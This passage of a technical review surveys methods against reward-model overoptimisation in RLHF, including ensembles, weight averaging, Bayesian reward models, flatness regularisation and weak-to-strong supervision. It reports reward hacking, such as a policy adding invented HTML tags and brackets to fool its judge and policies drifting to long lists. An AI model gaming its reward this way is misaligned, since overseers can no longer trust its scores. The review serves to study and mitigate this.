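The assumption that rewards are unrelated is unrealistic, because reward models work by generalising from one response to similar ones. The formula still described the experiments well. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. The same pattern held for the two smaller sizes of reward model when the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

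They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the results can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. They tested only best-of-n sampling and reweighting of existing responses. They did not test reinforcement learning, which can lead a policy to produce responses that its starting version would almost never write.

### Three ways to combine scores

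A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained for the same task from different random starts. If the members make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them should get lower scores from the others. Wang and colleagues used the average of ten reward models to find mislabelled pairs. Here, the combined score is the reward that trains the policy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to calculate it:

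- The mean is the average of the members' scores.
- The worst case is the lowest of the scores.
- The variance-penalised score is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a constant that sets the degree of caution.

Suppose three reward models score three responses to the same question. Response A is a good answer. Response B contains a strange phrase that the first model badly overrates. Response C is a long, well-formatted list that doesn't answer the question.

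| Response | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B: fools one model | 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| C: fools all three | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Between A and B, the mean picks the wrong response, and both cautious rules pick the right one. But all three rules rank C above A, because the models make the same mistake.

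Taking the lowest score in the ensemble makes sense only if the members' scores share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set one, so one member could score every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, and the minimum would then always come from that member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

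Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules come from a single formula:

cautious score = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over the members' scores r. The result approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. The variance-penalised score with λ = 1/(2β) approximates this formula, and is exact when the scores are normally distributed. The approximation can fall below every member's score, as it does for response B with β = 1, where it gives 0.23 and the exact formula gives 1.18.

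Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the coefficient of the KL penalty, which would leave no extra constant to tune. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, this rule gives λ = 50, whereas Coste and colleagues got their best results for best-of-n sampling with λ = 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients need not be equal and offer no experiments. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%, so a large λ would amplify a very rough estimate.

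### How well ensembles work

Coste and colleagues gave the most optimistic answer. They repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. In the main tests, they trained five reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on the same data for five epochs. The reward models differed only in the random initialisation of their last layer and in the order of the data.

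With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Selecting responses by the worst-case or variance-penalised score led to no observed overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean score still led to overoptimisation, because one member that greatly overrates a response can raise the average enough for that response to be chosen.

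Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited the policy's improvement. In this experiment, combining a cautious rule with a KL penalty worked better than using either alone.

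Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference labels. They compared ensembles of five separately pretrained reward models with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. With the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by the mean score of the separately pretrained members beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for members that shared a pretrained model and an average of 85.3% for single models. In reinforcement learning, policies trained against the separately pretrained ensembles also overoptimised least often.

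The two studies disagree about the best way to combine scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best or close to it, and that the worst case was generally inferior. The size of the reward models may explain part of the difference. On the summary task, the cautious rules did slightly better than the mean for the smaller models. Even those models had at least 220 million weights, compared with 44 million in the main tests by Coste and colleagues. The labels may matter too. Random flips are likely to give each member somewhat different mistakes, which the cautious rules can detect, whereas human annotators who prefer long answers teach every member the same preference.

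The choice of judge also affects how much overoptimisation a study finds. Eisenstein and colleagues first scored the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. They then used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data, and found more cases in which further training made responses worse. A judge trained on the same labels as the ensemble can make the same errors and so fail to detect overoptimisation.

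### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that about half of a policy's responses were lists after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, compared with about 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the original text. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led policies to leave out numbers, probably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. In each case, the ensemble's members all scored the change as an improvement, even though they came from different pretraining runs. The policy had moved so far from the training data that every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

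Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose that J members have errors of equal variance and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Averaging their scores then reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent members would:

effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

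With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 2.

They also bound how much true quality is lost by choosing the response with the highest average score from K candidates instead of the best one. On average, the loss is at most

2 · √(2v · log K)

where v describes the size of the error in the ensemble's mean, and the bound assumes that very large errors are rare. If v falls in proportion to the error variance, five members with a correlation of 0.5 lower the bound by 23% compared with a single model, and an unlimited number lower it by 29%. Independent errors would allow five members to lower it by 55%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar contrast for trained policies. If the reward models have no systematic bias, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n as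 their number n grows. If they share a bias, adding members doesn't remove it.

Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal an error they all share. If a response's true quality were one point lower and every member overrated it by one point more, their scores would stay the same, and so would their disagreement. No calculation based on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases, so developers need outside evidence, such as human judgements or an automatic checker.

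Even outside evidence can mislead if a developer measures each ensemble member's error against one imperfect judge, because the judge's random mistakes look like an error that all members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two judges with independent mistakes solve this, because the mistakes cancel when the developer compares the errors measured against each judge.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

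An ensemble of five reward models has to run five models on every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, instead averaged the weights of several reward models to produce a single model, which costs no more to run than any one of them. If φ₁ to φ_M are the lists of weights, the new model's weights are

φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless model. In one network, the first unit in a layer might respond to politeness and the second to length, while in the other the order is reversed. Both networks work, but averaging their weights mixes unrelated functions in each unit. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually avoid this because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance, so corresponding units keep similar functions. In tests with pairs of such reward models, the averaged model was at least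 as accurate as the two models were on average. Another explanation for why weight averaging works is that it finds flatter minima of the loss.

The models must still differ for averaging to help. Ramé and colleagues varied the learning rate, dropout rate and data order, and started the reward models from different checkpoints of one supervised training run. But they could not average the weights of models from separate pretraining runs, although such models made the better ensembles in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues. Weight averaging therefore saves computation, but the models it combines share more errors than separately pretrained ones.

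Ramé and colleagues also argue that weight averaging reduces the memorisation of wrong labels. Their simplified network has two parts. The first detects features of a response, and the second converts the detected features into a reward. Suppose that a share p of the training runs learn to use a certain feature. Averaging the scores of many runs gives that feature a strength of p. Averaging the weights reduces its detection to p and its effect on the reward to p, so its overall strength is p². If 90% of runs learn a general pattern and 20% learn a feature that helps to memorise wrong labels, then:

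| | General pattern | Memorised feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Averaging weights | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20 |

The argument assumes unrelated features and an unlimited number of runs. It also applies only to mistakes that vary between runs. If every run learns to prefer long answers, that preference has p = 1, and averaging the weights does not weaken it.

To test the argument, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels in a summary dataset and trained reward models on the result. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble that averaged scores, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies, but the differences were small. For the pair of models they plotted, the two methods differed in accuracy on new summaries by less than about one percentage point, and the models reproduced roughly 45 to 49% of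 the swapped labels however they were combined.

The effect on reinforcement learning was larger. A policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. The language model that had labelled the training data also judged these comparisons, so the result shows closer agreement with that model's preferences, not with people's. Averaging more models delayed the fall in quality but did not prevent it. Quality fell later with ten models than with six, but its peak was no higher.

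The experiments don't establish that weight averaging beats a full ensemble. Because of cost, Ramé and colleagues tested only one ensemble in reinforcement learning, which had two members and averaged their rewards. Their weight average of two models did better than that ensemble, but they did not test the cautious rules for combining rewards that worked best for Coste and colleagues at the same rate of label noise.

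### Cheaper ensembles and Bayesian reward models

Much of the compute an ensemble uses goes to running a full language model for every member. The members can instead share one language model and differ only in a final layer or in small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters). In its review of earlier work, *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that adapters reduced reward hacking more than separate final layers did. Adapters can change how the model represents a response, while separate final layers can only reweight a shared representation. Both designs start from one pretrained model, so neither provides the diversity of separate pretraining.

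A Bayesian reward model represents uncertainty within a single model by learning a range of plausible rewards for each response. In theory this could prevent overoptimisation entirely. In the mathematical model used by Aouad and colleagues, if each response's score is its expected true reward given all the labels, a policy's average score equals its average true reward, however strongly training optimises it. A response unlike anything in the data gets an average score rather than an extreme one, so optimisation eventually stops helping but never does harm. This result requires correct assumptions about how rewards vary and how annotators make mistakes, and a trained neural network satisfies them only roughly.

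One practical version treats only the last layer as uncertain. If z is the list of features that the language model computes for a response, and the last layer's weights have mean m and covariance matrix S, then the reward has mean m·z and variance z·Sz. The variance is large for combinations of features that were rare in training. Hahami and colleagues point out that this method needs only one run of the language model, and that the variance-penalised score is exact because the reward is normally distributed. But the method treats the features as certain, so if the language model gives a strange response the features of an ordinary one, the variance stays low and the policy can exploit the error.

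Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the features as well. Their model, BNRM, describes each response by a list of factors θ that can't be negative, and calculates the reward as

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

where the weights Φ are the same for every response and can't be negative either. Both θ and Φ are random quantities whose spread represents uncertainty. Training adds a penalty that favours values near zero, so each response activates only a few factors, and factors that don't help to predict preferences in general lose their weight.

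The table gives the percentage of pairs that reward models based on Gemma 2B ranked correctly after training on 40,000 examples. The first test set came from the same source as the training data.

| Test set | Ordinary model | Label smoothing | Ensemble | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 68.5 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 83.6 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 75.2 |
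| RewardBench | 64.5 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 72.5 |

The ensemble scored only one or two points higher than the ordinary model, while BNRM scored 5 to 13 points higher. With the newer Gemma 2 model, BNRM's gain shrank to between 3 and 4 points. When Duan and colleagues added 40% label noise, BNRM did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 10 to 20% noise.

BNRM also reduced the preference for long answers, a mistake that reward models tend to share. On pairs designed so that the worse response was longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for the ordinary model. An ensemble can't achieve this reduction if all its members prefer long answers. These comparisons don't show how much of the benefit comes from representing uncertainty and how much from using fewer factors.

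The evidence on overoptimisation itself is more limited. In best-of-n tests, the true reward fell under strong optimisation against the ordinary model but not against BNRM. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy before and after reinforcement learning with BNRM. They preferred the trained version in 51% of comparisons and the starting version in 31%. Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. A second policy improved from 44.9% to 52.4% on a test of following instructions, but fell from 72.5% to 60.7% on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion.

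## Do flat minima and other forms of regularisation help?

Ensembles and Bayesian reward models estimate which reward scores are unreliable. Regularisation instead steers training towards solutions that are less likely to fail. Most published trials of regularisation in alignment report gains, often of only a few percentage points. The gains tend to be larger when a policy is optimised heavily against an imperfect reward, but researchers rarely tuned the competing methods as carefully as their own.

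### Flat minima and how SAM finds them

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. For a network with one weight w and a minimum at w = 0, the loss nearby is roughly a·w²/2 above its lowest value, where a is the curvature. Moving w from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss if a is 1 and 0.5 if a is 100. New data shifts the loss surface slightly, so a network in a flat minimum should lose less accuracy on that data than one in a sharp minimum.

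Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced for image classifiers, minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights θ:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + e) with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a distance ρ uphill: e = ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖.
2. Compute a second gradient at the perturbed weights and apply it to the original ones: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ + e), where η is the learning rate.

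The second gradient nearly doubles the compute needed for ordinary supervised training. For small ρ, the worst loss is about L(θ) + ρ‖∇L(θ)‖, so SAM acts much like a penalty on the size of the gradient. In the example with a = 100, a weight at 0.01 has a gradient of 1. With ρ = 0.05, SAM uses a gradient of 6, which can push the weight out of the narrow valley. With a = 1, SAM's gradient is only 0.06, so the weight stays where it is.

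Researchers disagree about whether flatness causes good generalisation. Flat minima often coincide with good test results, and SAM has improved many supervised models. But Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that the usual measures of flatness depend on how the weights are scaled. If one multiplies the weights going into a ReLU unit by 10 and divides those coming out of it by 10, the network computes the same function and so generalises equally well, but the curvature along the outgoing weights is 100 times larger. Later versions of SAM adjust the perturbation to the size of the weights. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) also cites evidence that SAM doesn't always reach a flat minimum.

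The available theorems don't settle the dispute for language models. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (Le, Ngo Van and colleagues, 2025) proves that the GRPO loss on new data is at most the worst training loss near the current weights plus a term that grows with √(d/N), for d weights and N training examples. With 3 billion weights and 10,000 examples, √(d/N) is about 550. The extra term is then far larger than the loss can ever be, so the theorem puts no useful limit on the loss on new data.

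### A flatter DPO loss

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, use SAM to counter a side effect of DPO. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, and the freed probability tends to go to whatever output already had the highest probability, which may be neither response in the pair. As a result, even the chosen response can become less likely. In a simplified model with fixed features, Luo and colleagues prove that SAM slows this process.

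Their method, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer, which produces the logits (the scores the model converts into token probabilities), so it flattens the DPO training loss only with respect to changes in that layer. The output layer holds 4.6% of the weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. With Pythia-2.8B, the method added only 2 to 3% to training time.

The gains over plain DPO were mostly small. Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses rose from 56.4% to 60.5% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 34.8% to 36.6% on Reddit summaries. Mistral-7B gained 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, but only 0.8 on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.

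The tuning favoured logits-SAM, because Luo and colleagues tried three values of ρ but kept DPO at its recommended settings. Only ρ = 10⁻⁴ beat plain DPO on all four measures for Pythia-2.8B, and the main results use that value. Their final Mistral-7B model was only about 11% flatter than the DPO model, measured by total curvature.

In a safety test with Gemma-2B-IT, the refusal rate on held-out harmful prompts was 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% with logits-SAM. Every reported test rate is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests that the test had 65 prompts and that the logits-SAM model refused three more of them than the DPO model.

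These experiments use fixed preference pairs, so they don't test what happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model. The main tests also don't add label flips. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier analysis by Christina Baek and colleagues, which attributes SAM's resistance to label noise mainly to a part of the method other than the one that acts on the logits. Logits-SAM may therefore lack that resistance.

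### Flatness in reinforcement learning with a checker

Kim and colleagues apply SAM to GRPO to preserve the variety of a policy's answers. They make the GRPO loss on a fixed group of sampled answers flat with respect to the weights. This also flattens the reward objective, which is the negative of that loss. RLVR often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt (Pass@1) but concentrates probability on a few lines of reasoning. The original model may then solve more problems than the trained one when each gets 256 attempts per problem (Pass@256).

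The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with 95% confidence intervals over three training runs for Pass@256. The top three rows are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the last row shows results on a programming test.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, Flat-RLVR | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, Flat-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 ± 3.7 | 67.3 ± 3.0 |
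| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 ± 0.4 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5 | 18.2 | 59.4 ± 0.7 | 61.4 ± 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 56.7 | 54.5 | 85.6 ± 0.9 | 89.6 ± 1.6 |

Pass@256 improved in every row, but the intervals overlap in all the mathematics rows. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, nearly all the gain came from three competition sets of 30 problems each, while the result on the 500-problem set hardly changed. On the programming test the gain is clear, but Pass@1 fell by 2.2 points, and the untrained model still had a higher Pass@256 (91.5%).

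Flat-RLVR found a flatter solution. Adding random noise to the weights raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.44 after ordinary GRPO. However, the method also centres the gradients and varies ρ with the difficulty of the problem, so the results may not be due to SAM alone. Kim and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, and a well-tuned penalty might have preserved as much variety. SAM adds little to the training time here because generating answers takes most of it. A SAM step took 0.4% longer than an ordinary one, and the method uses SAM only on every fifth or tenth step, depending on the setting.

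Le and colleagues' method, GRPO-SG, is meant to reduce sharpness indirectly by keeping the gradient small, without a SAM step. A token's contribution to the gradient grows with 1 − p, where p is its probability, so unlikely tokens can dominate an update. GRPO-SG gives each token a weight that rises with its logit, which reduces the influence of unlikely tokens.

GRPO-SG raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on mathematics from 40.6% to 43.0% with one training set and from 41.2% to 42.3% with another. Gains were much larger on logic puzzles, from 42% to 63% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 75% to 91% for a 7-billion-parameter one. But an older method that gives less weight to unlikely tokens, and is not based on flatness, reached 52% and 89% on the same puzzles. The evidence that GRPO-SG finds flatter solutions is also weak. Le and colleagues observed a steadier gradient norm during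 training, but smaller token weights shrink the gradient directly, and the gradient is zero at any minimum, sharp or flat.

These mathematics and logic tests use a rule to check each answer against a known solution, so they provide little evidence about whether flatness protects a policy from a reward that is often wrong.

### Flat rewards and reward hacking

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address that question directly. Suppose that two responses mean almost the same thing but a reward model scores them very differently. If true quality changes smoothly with meaning, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy at a sharp peak of the reward is therefore probably exploiting an error. Their method makes the average reward flat with respect to the policy's weights by maximising

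average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Like SAM, it needs a second gradient at perturbed weights.

To check the argument, they trained a policy on Reddit summaries and had a larger "gold" reward model label its current responses. When the gradient norm fell during training, the smaller reward model's loss on those responses fell too. This is direct evidence from the shifted distribution that policy optimisation creates. Most tests of flatness don't cover that distribution.

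They then compared four kinds of training. The AlpacaFarm columns give win rates against reference answers for Qwen2.5 policies of three sizes. The GSM8K columns give true accuracy on school mathematics problems after training in which a small language model rewarded the answers.

| Regularisation | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
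| None | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

On GSM8K, the policy trained without regularisation learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5B model's true accuracy collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented this and beat the KL penalty by 12 to 17 points. On AlpacaFarm, it beat the KL penalty by under two points for the smaller policies and by 6.4 points for the largest.

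The comparison is also fairer than most, because on AlpacaFarm Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method's strength at each model size. But GPT-4.1-nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the AlpacaFarm answers, so a bias in its judgement would not count as an error.

The method in the third row uses a KL penalty and regularly resets its reference to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiment with different reward models. With the most accurate reward model, this method did slightly better than the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty's advantage was largest with weaker reward models.

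The theory assumes that responses vary continuously, which is hard to define for text. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so true quality isn't smooth. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward can have a flat maximum in the wrong place. A general preference for long answers could produce one that gradient regularisation would not detect, because the reward would rise gradually with length instead of forming a sharp peak.

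### Rewards that survive later fine-tuning

A safe model can lose its safety training when someone fine-tunes it for another task, even a harmless one such as school mathematics. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) look for policies whose reward stays high when the policy itself changes. Instead of perturbing the weights, their method, FRPO, considers every policy within a given KL divergence of the current one and maximises the lowest average reward among them. For each prompt, this leads to maximising

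−λ · log(average of exp(−r/λ))

over the policy's responses, where r is the reward and a smaller λ means more caution. Hahami and colleagues' cautious score has the same form, but averages over reward models instead of responses.

Suppose one policy earns rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 on four equally likely responses, and another earns 0.7 on all four. The first policy has the higher average reward, 0.75 against 0.7. But with λ = 0.2, its FRPO score is only 0.27, while the second policy's is 0.7. FRPO penalises the first policy's inconsistency because fine-tuning could easily make the bad response more common.

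Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO or FRPO, and both versions solved 73.0% of a 500-problem test. After further training on programming, the GRPO version solved 42.3% of the same test, while the FRPO version with λ = 2 solved 64.5%. Both improved about equally at programming. λ = 2 was the best of seven values, but the other six also beat GRPO, by 2 to 21 points. In separate experiments, FRPO-trained models kept more of their safety training after fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics.

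GRPO with SAM retained more of the safety reward than plain GRPO but less than FRPO. This makes sense if how much fine-tuning changes behaviour matters more than how far it moves the weights. However, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested many values of λ for FRPO but used SAM's default radius. FRPO also treats the reward as correct, so it would make a policy consistently good at earning a mistaken reward.

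### Keeping a reward model's language ability

A reward model starts from a language model that already represents grammar, facts and tone in its hidden states (the vectors it computes for each token). But the new last layer that outputs the reward, the reward head, starts with random weights. Early gradients pass through this random head and can distort the pretrained features before the head has learned anything useful.

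Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original output layer beside the reward head and train both on the same hidden states:

loss = (1 − α) · reward loss + α · text-generation loss

In the default version, the text-generation loss is −log σ(β log π(y⁺|x)), which falls as the model gives the chosen response a higher probability. With a weight of α = 0.01, this loss lightly constrains the hidden states so that they stay useful for generating text. The method, called GRM, needs only one reward model and no extra data.

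This suits an adapted language model better than stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) points out that weight decay assumes the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. A better centre for a pretrained model is its starting weights, because moving towards zero erases what it has learned, so the paper limits how far the model moves from its fine-tuned starting version. GRM is more selective, letting the weights move freely as long as the hidden states still support good text. Yang and colleagues did not compare GRM with stronger weight decay, but weight decay, dropout and LoRA failed to help in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments.

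The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2B reward models on two out-of-distribution test sets, HHH-Alignment first and MT-Bench second. "Frozen" means only the reward head was trainable.

| Training pairs | Ordinary | Frozen | Ensemble of three | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 65.1 / 67.7 | 68.8 / 67.6 | not tested | 71.9 / 69.8 |
| 40,000 | 70.3 / 69.1 | 68.6 / 68.2 | 72.2 / 71.1 | 78.7 / 73.0 |
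| 400,000 | 73.4 / 71.2 | 66.4 / 69.5 | 76.8 / 73.7 | 79.8 / 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the whole model gave worse results on HHH-Alignment than leaving its features unchanged, which supports the idea that training distorts them. With more data, training the whole model worked better. GRM beat both at every dataset size, and BNRM later scored higher than GRM with 40,000 pairs.

GRM also did well when a policy was optimised against it. Yang and colleagues trained policies using PPO without a KL penalty and scored them with a larger gold reward model. The gold score began to fall early with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM. GRM also held up when they flipped 25% of the training labels. In 100 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the GRM-trained policy beat one trained with an ordinary reward model 68% of the time and lost 27% of the time. But these tests don't show how much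 GRM would add to a tuned KL penalty. Yang and colleagues also tested different values of α on the benchmarks in the table, but used only one setting for label smoothing, for example.

A later study, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), got worse results with GRM. It tested text-generation weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. GRM scored between about 45 and 65, always below an ordinary reward model. Yang and colleagues had already found that 0.1 was too high, so three of the four weights were too high. The poor result at 0.01 is harder to dismiss, but Yang and colleagues recommend a lower weight, 0.001, when the reward head is a single linear layer, and the best weight also depends on the exact form of the text-generation loss.

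Reward models can also learn smoothness directly. *reWordBench* (2025) describes a regulariser that trains a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. The regularised model lost less accuracy when the researchers altered its inputs, even in ways unlike paraphrasing, and an AI judge preferred the responses the model selected. The improvement did not extend to safety questions, probably because the training data contained no examples explicitly about safety.

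## Do noisy-label methods help when a weaker model supervises a stronger one?

Most classic noisy-label methods helped little when OpenAI's researchers tried them on labels from a weaker model. The main exception, bootstrapping, closed most of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels in some settings, but made results worse in others. Newer methods do better, but the most successful ones need true labels from a related task. Labels from a weak model are difficult to correct for because their errors follow a pattern that a stronger model can learn.

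### How much plain training recovers

Burns and colleagues wanted to know how well people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models to stand in for the people. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels.
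3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image-recognition test, AlexNet, which had 56.6% accuracy, supervised a newer network. The newer network reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels, a PGR of 41.5%. If it had copied AlexNet exactly, its PGR would have been zero.

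The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, all converted to yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, the stronger model could recover more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but it recovered almost none with the smallest supervisors. Reward models trained on ChatGPT's preference data usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

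Burns and colleagues improved reward models most by first training the student to generate the responses in the comparison data, ignoring which ones people preferred. This required no better labels and raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training.

### The confidence loss is a bootstrapping loss

Plain training teaches the student to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues therefore added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. Let p be the student's probability that the answer is "yes", and w the supervisor's probability, which serves as the weak label. The student's hardened prediction h is 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The cross-entropy loss for a target q is

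CE(q) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and the confidence loss is

(1 − α) · CE(w) + α · CE(h)

where α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the two terms combine into one:

CE((1 − α) · w + α · h)

This is ordinary training on a target that mixes the recorded label with the student's own prediction, converted to a hard label. Scott Reed and colleagues proposed such targets in 2014 for training image classifiers on noisy labels, and called the method bootstrapping.

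Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.3 while the student gives it 0.8. The gradient is proportional to the student's probability minus the target. Plain training uses a target of 0.3, which pulls the student strongly towards "no". With α = 0.5 the target is 0.65, and the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.15. With α = 0.75 the target is 0.825, so training slightly strengthens the student's disagreement with the supervisor.

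The confidence loss also preserves the student's mistakes when the supervisor is right, so it helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. This is more likely for a large student. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

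Burns and colleagues raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, so the student learned from the supervisor before relying on its own predictions. They also set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". Because they had balanced the datasets beforehand, this threshold gave the student correct information about how common each answer was. It made little difference for most datasets but helped significantly in a few. Simpler confidence losses without this threshold gave negative results, as did those they tried on very unbalanced data.

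Burns and colleagues also use "bootstrapping" for a different technique, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one, up to the largest. The technique improved results on chess, where plain training worked well when the supervisor and student were close in size but badly when the gap was large. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all for reward models.

### What did not work

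An appendix to the same paper lists methods that failed to beat plain training or did so only in some settings:

- Generalised cross-entropy brought no improvement. Neither did adding random noise to the weak labels.
- Stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA also failed to help, although all three should make it harder to fit wrong labels.
- Training a new last layer before the rest of the network, which is meant to protect pretrained features, brought no gain. Averaging the weights over the course of training didn't help either.
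- Data augmentation had the student rephrase each question and penalised it for changing its answer. This made no difference on the datasets they tried.
- Confidence filtering kept only the 5 to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. It helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but was no longer useful once 70 to 80% were.

Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments were preliminary and that they did not tune each method well. None of the listed methods gave an easy gain, but these results don't show how much careful tuning would help.

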